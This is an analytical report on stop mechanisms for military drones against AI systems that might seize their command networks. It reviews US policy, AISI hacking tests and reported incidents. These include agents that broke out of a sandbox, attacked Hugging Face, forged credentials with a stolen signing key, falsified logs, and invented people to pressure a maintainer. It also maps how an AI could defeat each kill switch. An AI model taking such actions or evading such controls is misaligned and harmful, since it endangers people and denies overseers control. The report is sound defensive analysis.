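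The directive also requires designers to minimize failures, but its glossary defines this loosely, as reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The definition expressly rules out seeking the lowest possible risk by never attacking. That is reasonable for a weapon, but it also means that an official can reject a safer design, such as a drone that lands whenever jamming cuts its link, because it would fail too many missions.

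### The missing lost-link clause

The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous drones from choosing new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version has no separate clause to replace that rule and mentions degraded communications only in its list of things that can cause a weapon to fail.

The directive still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets an operator has selected, which limits the effect of the change. A drone designed to choose its own targets once jamming starts would therefore be an autonomous weapon and would normally need approval from senior officials. But the 2012 rule stated directly what a semi-autonomous weapon must not do after losing its link. Engineers now have to infer this from the definition, and senior officials can approve a weapon that does what the old rule prohibited in semi-autonomous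 ones.

### Approvals, waivers and new software

Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. At the first review they check, among other things, that the weapon will end its attacks or ask for instructions if it cannot stay within its limits.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which probably include most of the drones that American forces use, are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, provided the weapons target equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The rule on ending attacks still applies under a waiver, but senior officials don't check that the weapon complies with it.

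The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. In July, Just Security interpreted the directive as not currently authorizing any offensive autonomous weapons and knew of no reports to the contrary, but the Pentagon had not directly confirmed this. The defense secretary must report to Congress each year through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the military has approved and deployed, and the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver.

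The directive places some checks on software updates. A weapon needs a new review if an update changes its algorithms so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it, and testers must confirm that changes have not degraded "critical safety features". The directive also requires the Pentagon to show, before fielding a weapon, that it can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. A fast update channel would also help anyone who controlled it to remove a stop mechanism from many weapons quickly. The directive does not require any stop mechanism to be out of reach of an update.

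### The update due in September

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the current rule, which suggests that no new version was public by then. The law requires the defense secretary to report any change to the congressional defense committees within 30 days, but not to the public. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some of the new rules may stay secret.

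Under the White House order NSPM-11, the updated directive should ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and the Pentagon must review the directive every year. The order also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed".

NSPM-11 comes closer than the 2023 directive to acknowledging that an AI system might not obey. It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which excludes any AI system, even one that relays every order. But the memorandum relies mostly on testing, contract terms and research to secure obedience. It does not specify how anyone would take corrective action against a system that also controlled the monitoring equipment.

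NSPM-11's aims are also in some tension. A weapon that accepts a stop order over the radio is easier for its own side to control, but an adversary who steals the signing key can disable it, which NSPM-11 forbids. The simplest way to satisfy that prohibition could be to remove the remote stop, but NSPM-11 also requires controllability and does not settle which should take priority.

### A doctrine for attacks that AI begins

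The military's targeting doctrine, its official procedure for deciding what to attack, is moving toward less human involvement. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News obtained the unpublished document and described it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV.

According to that account, people currently start each action, but the doctrine's new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems that call for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them.

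A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the chapter, which is about the future, because the official was describing the present. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said on the day of the report that the department was building an "interoperable network of AI agents" to give commanders information faster. If the later stage arrives, attacks will not need a person to start them, and someone will have to notice a bad one in time to stop it.

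An officer who monitors many weapons at once may have little time to notice a problem. If one officer monitors 20 systems and each starts an action every two minutes, the officer has an average of six seconds for each action. At a congressional hearing in September, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, doubted that a person in this position could recognize a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. A stop button alone doesn't demonstrate control either, because the officer has to know that something is wrong before pressing it.

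### Ten projects under the AI guidelines

Being able to deactivate a weapon that behaves badly is not much use if nobody monitors it. In October 2026, Congress's audit office, the GAO, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project, including systems that identify targets automatically. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which encourage monitoring.

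Most of the ten projects reviewed, out of more than 300, had taken at least first steps toward the tenets. Some were at an early stage, and the results cannot be generalized to the whole department. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a 2021 memo, which is not binding as an instruction would be. The office that helps teach them had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026, and the GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

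### What states have agreed

In November 2023 the US State Department issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. It recommends safeguards that include the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior, in wording close to the Pentagon's own principle. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Russia and China had not.

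Binding rules would most likely come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the protocol on mines. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and gave the work to a group of government experts in 2017. In 2023 that group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit what these weapons can attack and how long, where and on what scale they operate. States have also proposed self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms to the group.

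UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Instead, at a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November, states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

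The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding treaty. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or have effects people cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. Since 2021, its proposed restrictions have included limits on how long and over what area a weapon can operate, and enough human supervision for someone to intervene and deactivate it in time.

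In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations on an international instrument on autonomous weapons. In March, the Congressional Research Service counted only about 30 countries that had called for an outright ban on lethal autonomous weapons, so most of the 163 probably want something narrower. The United States does not support a ban. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, and in December 2024 it was one of three states that voted against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons, which 166 supported. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so the 163 states cannot outvote those that object.

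### Rules written for human enemies

The directive's list of causes of failure is open-ended and includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" alongside enemy action. Testers must also analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior," so the drafters knew that a weapon's own software could behave in ways its owners didn't expect. But nothing in the directive specifically addresses a command system that acts against its commanders. The tampering clause is about unauthorized parties, and an AI system that the Pentagon installed to plan missions or distribute orders would be authorized.

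The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover most command software. Just Security predicts that autonomy will shift from individual weapons to the networks that connect them, which would put more of it outside the directive's rules. Counting targeting software as a weapon, as Bondar and Mande of CSIS propose, would close part of this gap. The software would then need deactivation procedures and protection against tampering, and senior officials would have to review it if it counted as autonomous.

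Colijn and Podar, who described the army unit that treats its recall as an obstacle, argue more broadly that even thorough testing cannot make these weapons predictable. People cannot easily follow how the AI reaches a decision, and a system may learn to score well in training without learning what its designers wanted. A goal that seemed right in training may also produce different behavior in the field. If they are right, a rule that relies on tests before fielding will let some dangerous weapons through.

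Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, offered some support for this view at the September hearing. He said that AI based on statistics can respond very differently to small changes in its inputs, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a complex system made a recommendation. He thought lawmakers should focus more on how a system fails and whether anyone can audit it afterward than on how autonomous it is.

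Defenders of the existing approach answer that fixed technical rules would not fit every weapon. In a 2018 paper, the US government said that the directive's requirement for "appropriate" levels of human judgment is a flexible standard, which can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. Another American paper that year argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Supporters can also point out that the directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and new tests after software changes.

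These are good reasons not to prescribe one stop mechanism for every weapon. They address defection less well, because a weapon's accuracy does not help if the wrong party chooses the target, and a system that behaves well to gain influence would also behave well in tests. A flexible rule could still require each weapon to have at least one stop mechanism that does not rely on the command network, and let designers choose between a timer, a separate receiver and a manual arming step. The 2023 directive and NSPM-11 contain no such requirement. The mine protocol already has one for scattered anti-personnel mines, because their self-destruct mechanisms and batteries have to work without a message from anyone.

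## Whether AI systems could take over a military command network

A stop mechanism outside the command network is worth building only if an AI system could take over that network and might try to. Most of the public evidence on whether one could comes from tests in which researchers told a model to break into a simulated network. The evidence on whether one would try comes from tests in which AI agents did things nobody had told them to do.

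### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network is small, with about 20 computers, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

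In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of a cyberattack simulation called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes computers that control machinery. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

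With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and one that succeeds six times could have a rate from about 26 to 88 percent, so some of the improvement on The Last Ones may be luck. The networks were also easy targets because nobody was defending them and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say how the model would do against a well-defended one.

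### The harder test of December 2026

AISI then spent five months building a better-protected network, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive research. The network has a dedicated computer for administrators, protected internal traffic and software that automatically blocks suspicious programs. AISI had planted weaknesses in the earlier simulations for the model to find, but it left no deliberate way into this one.

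AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved the cybersecurity test in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took five hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

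Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95 percent confidence, that the model's success rate on this network is above 78 percent. They are much weaker evidence about its success rate on other networks. Most importantly, no security team was watching this one. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against carrying out cyberattacks, and one of Windows' stronger protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

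Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, and gave no evidence that a model could evade "a capable security operations team" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), meaning that the models could probably do more with better tools and a bigger budget. This is compatible with Haigh's warning, which concerned defenders who actively respond to an attack.

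### What testers found in American weapons

The best public account of how weapons hold up against such attacks dates from October 2018, when the GAO reviewed security tests the Pentagon had run between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development. The testers routinely found serious weaknesses, often with simple tools and without being noticed. One two-person team took an hour to get into a weapon's computers and a day to gain full control. In another program, officials had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test. Some officials told the GAO that their weapons were secure and that the tests were unrealistic.

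Cyber defenses have improved since then, though it is hard to tell by how much. The Pentagon's test office reported in early 2019 that its testers were finding some systems harder to break into, but that defenses were not improving faster than the abilities of likely enemies. In 2021 the GAO found that programs were testing more, but three of the five programs whose contracts it examined had signed them without any cybersecurity requirements. The test office has since begun keeping some findings in a nonpublic version of its annual report, and in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half.

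A model that can solve Zero Energy is probably at least as skilled as the two testers who needed a day. But the testers had the Pentagon's permission and physical access to the weapon's computers, which an AI on a distant network would not have.

### Isolated networks, encryption hardware and keys

American forces keep secret and top secret information on networks separate from the public internet. Files can pass between a classified network and a less protected one only through controlled gateways or on storage devices that people carry. An AI outside a classified network would first have to get into it, as ordinary malicious software has done. In 2008 a malicious program spread from an infected flash drive at a base in the Middle East onto classified American networks, and the Pentagon spent more than a year removing it.

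Dedicated encryption devices protect the links between sites. Staff load keys into each device from a handheld unit and replace them on a schedule. The device does the encryption itself, so the computers attached to it never handle the keys. Without the keys, an AI that tapped the cable could cut the link, but it could not read the orders or insert its own. However, the device encrypts whatever the attached computers send it, including messages from a program that isn't authorized to send them.

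The codes themselves may also become less secure. In December 2026 the National Security Agency called discoveries by leading AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. It is unclear how far this applies to military encryption. A flaw in a signature method would be worse than a flaw in a cipher, because it could let an AI forge orders without stealing a key.

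Signing keys are harder for an AI to reach when people control them. The authority can store a key in a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without releasing the key, and the device can require an officer to insert a token and approve each signature. An AI could not then sign a command through network access alone, although it might still deceive the officer into approving one.

Having an officer approve each signature works well for rare orders but badly for frequent ones. If 1,000 drones each need a new permission every ten minutes, someone has to approve 100 signatures a minute. No officer could check that many, so software would have to request and approve most of them. An AI system with that job could get valid permissions for the drones without stealing the signing key.

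### AI agents inside command systems

Isolation, encryption and key custody protect a network mainly against outsiders, but the Pentagon is installing AI systems inside its own networks. In June 2026 it announced that it would field AI tools for managing battles, supporting decisions and choosing targets. Its planned network of AI agents is part of this effort. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, Claude has already run on the Pentagon's classified networks and supported operations in Iran. The Pentagon has started removing it because of a dispute with Anthropic.

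The Pentagon's chief AI officer promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". It is unclear whether any of the planned agents will be able to send an order to a weapon, or request a signature for one, without a person's approval. An agent that only summarizes reports would be much further from controlling a drone, though it could still mislead the officer who does. But some targeting specialists hope that more AI in the process will catch mistakes, for instance by automatically checking a proposed target against public maps.

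The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could bring much of the drone force under one headquarters. According to Vincent, its leaders want it to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027 and intended to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. Such a command needs legislation, but according to their memo, the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each of the armed services will also set up its own component.

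The command's approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons, and it does not mention putting AI in charge. But a single headquarters will probably favor common software and shared networks, because these are cheaper and let different drones work together. They would also let one compromised system reach more weapons than it could in today's separate programs.

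Armies that distrust their suppliers have another reason to run models on their own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot later change or withdraw the downloaded copies. In July, AISI found that the best of these models were roughly as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Using such a model would meet the White House's demand that no company be able to disable a military AI system. But the army would have to do all the monitoring itself, and anyone who could alter the model could remove its safeguards.

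Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states publicly say they want to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. They also found no public evidence in 2025 that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyber weapon, but they thought states might build one to retaliate automatically if an attack cut off their leaders. Such an AI system would have both the skill to break into networks and standing permission to do it.

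### The drone that did not kill its operator

The best-known account of an AI weapon attacking its own side describes a simulation that was never run. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator refused permission to attack. When its trainers penalized it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News organizations around the world reported that the simulation had taken place.

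The Air Force denied having run such a simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military, although he considered the outcome plausible. Like Colijn and Podar's example of a unit that resists its recall, the story illustrates the problem but is not evidence that any system has behaved this way.

In laboratory experiments, researchers have found that AI models sometimes interfere with attempts to shut them down, particularly when a shutdown would keep them from finishing a task.

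### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

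The agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also attacked OpenAI's own research computers. On 13 July they obtained the signing key of an internal software service and used it to forge administrator credentials, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster. Software on the network could evidently reach that key, which a well-designed signing device would prevent. Still, the theft shows that AI agents will go after signing keys without being told to.

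METR inferred that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for solutions online. METR's account seems to explain the later stages better, because OpenAI says that most agents already had the correct answer. They feared that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

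On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test. Nothing in the two investigations suggests that they planned to seize power, as AI systems do in the defection scenario. Many had impossible tasks. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Military planners also set tasks that turn out to be impossible, and an agent that will not accept failure could be dangerous in a command network whatever its motive.

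The incident also bears on whether AI systems could coordinate without advance planning. More than 50 agents joined the message board within hours of the first message. One agent took charge and sent about a tenth of the assignments while it was active. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. But agents also interfered with each other's work, and one group complained that another had ignored its requests to pause. They coordinated well enough to break into a company, but running a war would take far more coordination.

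Some agents recognized that they were going too far. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. In a command network, where agents would constantly pass on requests, one misbehaving agent could therefore influence many others.

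METR's findings are limited because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable, and some of the agents' messages were missing from the records. About 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale. An army that reviews its agents' logs after an incident could face the same problem.

### 122 runs with internet access

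AISI had its own incident later that month, when it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, again with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. This time the agents didn't have to break out, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

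Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That figure is not a reliable general rate, because most of the actions belonged to one connected effort, and later agents reused material an earlier one had left. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI is not sure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

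In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. An AI would have to do something similar to misuse a weapon's update channel. The maintainer refused, but AISI thought human review had succeeded only narrowly in several cases and had depended on people being alert.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its evaluations by 1 October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The July attack was therefore not unique, but the rate of such incidents is unknown because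 nobody has counted the runs in which agents behaved.

Newer models may behave better. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authority better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. OpenAI acknowledges that such tests are less reliable when a model can tell it is being tested. Even if the improvement is real, an army that gave the new model ten times as much work would see about five times as many flags. GPT-6 Astra is also one of the two models that solved Zero Energy, so although it seems less inclined to break rules, it could do much more damage when it does.

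### How long people took to notice

No publicly known incident of this kind has involved a weapon or a military command network. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI and AISI owned, and staff could end the runs without putting anyone in danger. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the first alert. OpenAI began stopping its runs on 19 July, the day its monitoring flagged unusual activity.

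It took longer to notice what the agents were doing. The agents in AISI's test had been acting against real people since 25 July, three days before the alert. At OpenAI, one team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for about a week by the time of OpenAI's alert. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

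A military network would probably have more people watching it than a research cluster does, though the GAO's October survey of AI projects gives some reason to doubt this. There would also be much less time to respond. AISI responded within an hour, which was fast enough for agents that were writing code and sending messages, but a drone with 40 minutes of battery would have landed or struck something by then.

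## How each mechanism fares against an AI that controls the network

Whether a kill switch would still work depends on which of the five points of compromise the AI systems controlled. The table below considers each point separately and assumes that people still control the other four. "Backfires" means that an AI could use the mechanism to disable weapons whose crews were still loyal. Expiring permissions share a row with code locks because they work like locks that close again by themselves.

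| Mechanism | Links | Signing keys | Update channel | Onboard computer | Supply and maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruct timer | Works | Works | Works on its own circuit | Works on its own circuit | Works until the next servicing |
| Remote deactivation | Fails | Backfires | Fails without a separate receiver | Fails without a separate receiver | Works until the next servicing |
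| Geofence | Works if the position is right | Backfires if adjustable by radio | Works only in a separate unit | Works only in a separate unit | Works until the next servicing |
| Limited endurance | Works | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| Code lock or expiring permission | Works, but can backfire | Fails | Works on its own circuit | Works on its own circuit | Works if tampering ruins the weapon |

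An AI that controlled several parts of the system would defeat any mechanism that fails when one of those parts is compromised. If it controlled the communication links and the signing keys, for example, it could block stop orders, redraw adjustable geofences and issue its own permissions, but the weapon's timer and battery would still run down.

### Links and signing keys

An AI that controlled every link to a drone could defeat a stop order by not delivering it. If the drone returned a signed receipt that the AI could not forge for each order, headquarters would at least learn that the order had not arrived, but it would still have no other way to reach the drone.

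A drone with an expiring permission stops if it receives no renewal. Patell and Guest make a related point about locks that respond to signs of an attack. They write that hiding a signal often takes only jamming, while faking one may take a valid signature, which is probably harder. They add that the reverse may hold for physical sensors, because creating a false radar or seismic reading may be easier than hiding a real one. A geofence keeps its stored boundary when the links are lost, but it also relies on a sensor, so false satellite signals can still mislead it.

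A closed code lock stays closed when the links fail, but one that a crew has already opened stays open unless the permission expires. The AI could also withhold codes from loyal crews.

An AI with the signing keys could sign permissions for the drones it wanted to use and stop orders for everyone else's drones, without blocking any messages. People who still controlled the links could send stop orders too, but the AI could answer with signed orders to resume. The outcome would then depend on whose message arrived last, unless the drone's designers had required a person to restart a stopped drone by hand.

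The keys would also let the AI redraw any geofence that accepts new boundaries by radio, perhaps to stop loyal units from taking off from their own airfields. Having a technician load the boundary by cable before the flight avoids this. Timers and batteries do not check signatures, so the keys do not affect them unless the timer accepts reset messages.

### Software that someone can replace

A software update could leave the stop button on the operator's screen but remove the code in the drone that acts on it, and nobody would notice until someone pressed the button. An update could disable any other software stop mechanism that the update channel can reach in the same way, including lost-link routines and most geofences. DJI used an ordinary update to replace the locked zones in its geofencing with warnings.

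A timer, lock or receiver on its own circuit survives a malicious update if the update channel does not reach that circuit. The drawback is that technicians could not repair it remotely. If a fault appeared in the circuit on 10,000 drones and each repair took 15 minutes, fixing them all would take 2,500 hours of labor. That is expensive but manageable, and it is a reason to keep the device as simple as NASA kept Safeguard.

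People can also check whether someone has changed the software. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper from the research nonprofit Forethought, recommends taking a digital fingerprint of an AI model right after training and keeping copies in several safe places. A fingerprint is a short number that a computer calculates from the whole file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. A technician could check a drone's software this way, using a handheld reader that never connects to the command network. The check would catch a replacement, but not a flaw that predates the first fingerprint.

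An AI that controls the onboard computer defeats the same mechanisms faster, because it needs no update. The unit that ignores its recall in Colijn and Podar's example needs no help from the rest of the network. A separate circuit still helps if it can cut off something the weapon needs, such as power to the motors or current to the detonator. But a timer or battery only limits how long the AI can misuse the drone.

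### Supply and maintenance

Limited endurance fails only if the AI can refuel, recharge or rearm the weapon. An AI that controls maintenance can also weaken the other mechanisms by having a drone's timer replaced, its safety receiver removed or a different boundary loaded. The best protection is a lock that ruins the weapon if anyone tampers with it, but cheap drones rarely have one.

Supply and maintenance are probably the hardest of the five points for an AI to take over, because people still do most of the work. In the earlier example of 1,000 drones, a walkout by the ground crews brought every aircraft down within 40 minutes.

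### A fleet of 10,000 drones

Suppose an army has 10,000 drones, and each needs a permission that expires after 24 hours. The army spreads the renewals evenly through the day, so it issues about 417 an hour. Officers then realize that AI systems have taken over the command software, and they stop signing renewals. The AI systems do not have the signing keys, and no software update can alter the circuit that checks permissions.

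At that moment some permissions have a few minutes left and others have almost a full day. After *t* hours, the number of drones with a valid permission is

10,000 × (1 − *t*/24).

That gives 9,583 drones after one hour, 7,500 after six, 5,000 after 12 and none after 24.

If the AI holds the keys, it signs the renewals itself and no permission lapses. The result is the same if the AI runs the software that requests signatures and the officers approve whatever it submits.

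An AI might also obtain the keys partway through the shutdown. If it did so after six hours, 2,500 drones would already have stopped. The AI could restart them at once if they accepted any valid permission, but if a person had to restart each one by hand, it would be left with the other 7,500. Soldiers would find the manual restart a nuisance after every spell of jamming, but it would prevent an AI with stolen keys from reviving drones that had already stopped.

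Short-range drones that people service by hand run out of battery long before their permissions expire. Permissions matter more for weapons that can stay usable for long periods, such as loitering munitions already in their launchers, uncrewed boats and submarines, and any drones that machines can recharge and rearm.

### How long a permission should last

An army that expects heavy jamming will want longer permissions. If the same 10,000 drones had seven-day permissions, renewed evenly over the week, half would lapse in three and a half days and the rest by the end of the seventh day. The table shows how many drones would have stopped after different lengths of time without renewals:

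| Time without renewals | Stopped, 24-hour permissions | Stopped, seven-day permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2,500 | 357 |
| 12 hours | 5,000 | 714 |
| 24 hours | 10,000 | 1,429 |
| 3 days | 10,000 | 4,286 |
| 7 days | 10,000 | 10,000 |

These numbers are the same whether an enemy is jamming the renewals or the army's own officers are withholding them, because the drone cannot distinguish between the two. Six hours of jamming would disable a quarter of the army's drones if permissions last 24 hours and less than 4 percent if they last seven days. In a defection, the seven-day permissions would leave people facing armed drones for up to a week. The fleet would have a total of 840,000 hours of permitted operation left, compared with 120,000 under 24-hour permissions.

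How often the army renews permissions matters as well as how long they last. If it renewed every 24-hour permission once an hour, each drone would always have at least 23 hours left. Jamming could then last 23 hours without disabling any drones. But in a defection, all 10,000 drones would keep working for those 23 hours and then stop within the next hour. The army would also have to issue 10,000 renewals an hour, which would push it toward signing them automatically.

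If each drone needed one renewal a day, a single officer working around the clock would have less than nine seconds for each signature. If permissions lasted seven days, the officer would have about a minute. It would be better to divide the work among the people who already handle the drones. If 500 crew chiefs each renewed 20 permissions a day, they could look at each drone and know why it needed to fly.

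An AI that controlled the links could exploit this trade-off before it defected by causing outages that looked like enemy jamming. Commanders might respond by lengthening the permissions. Designers could guard against this by building a maximum length into the circuit that checks permissions, so that a drone would refuse any permission lasting more than, say, three days.

### Two stops with the same weakness

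No stop mechanism works on every weapon. Suppose that each of the 10,000 drones has a timer and a separate stop receiver, and each mechanism fails on 5 percent of the drones. If the failures are independent, the number on which both fail is

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 25.

If both mechanisms fail for the same reason, such as a shared battery, they fail on the same 500 drones, which keep working.

Real cases usually fall between these extremes. If a tenth of each mechanism's failures came from a shared cause, both would fail on about 70 drones, nearly three times as many as with full independence. Adding a third mechanism with the same weakness would lower that only to about 51, because the shared cause alone accounts for 50. Finding and removing the shared cause would help more than adding a fourth mechanism. In the M85 bomblet, the shared cause was the detonator that both fuzes used.

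The 5 percent figure also covers only accidental faults. An AI trying to keep the drones working would look for a weakness common to all of them, and if it found one, a mechanism that failed on 5 percent of drones in tests could fail on every one.

Forethought explains how such a weakness might become widespread. If one AI developer's systems were much better than the rest at designing weapons, they might design most military AI systems. If they worked in a hurry, they might reuse the same techniques and software in many weapons, so a few vulnerabilities could compromise most of an arsenal. The paper is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, but a shared vulnerability would be just as useful to an AI acting for itself.

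### More suppliers and separate chains of command

Forethought proposes that militaries develop their AI systems with models from several independent AI developers. Suppose each supplier's software has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that the AI can exploit. An army that buys all 10,000 drones from one supplier has a 10 percent chance of losing control of all of them. If it buys 2,000 from each of five suppliers, and their flaws are independent, the chance of losing them all falls to one in 100,000.

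The average loss is 1,000 drones in both cases. Using five suppliers reduces the already small chance of a disastrous loss, but it raises the chance of losing at least one group to 41 percent.

An AI might be able to seize power even if it controlled only some of the drones. Forethought notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These small forces succeeded because other units did not intervene. Two thousand drones could likewise be decisive if the other 8,000 stayed on the ground.

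Forethought points out that separate contractors would still share a single point of failure if they all relied on AI systems from the same developer. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* argues that using several suppliers makes a country less dependent on any one of them but also makes it less clear who is responsible. If a stop order failed, the makers of the drone, the radio and the command software could each blame the others.

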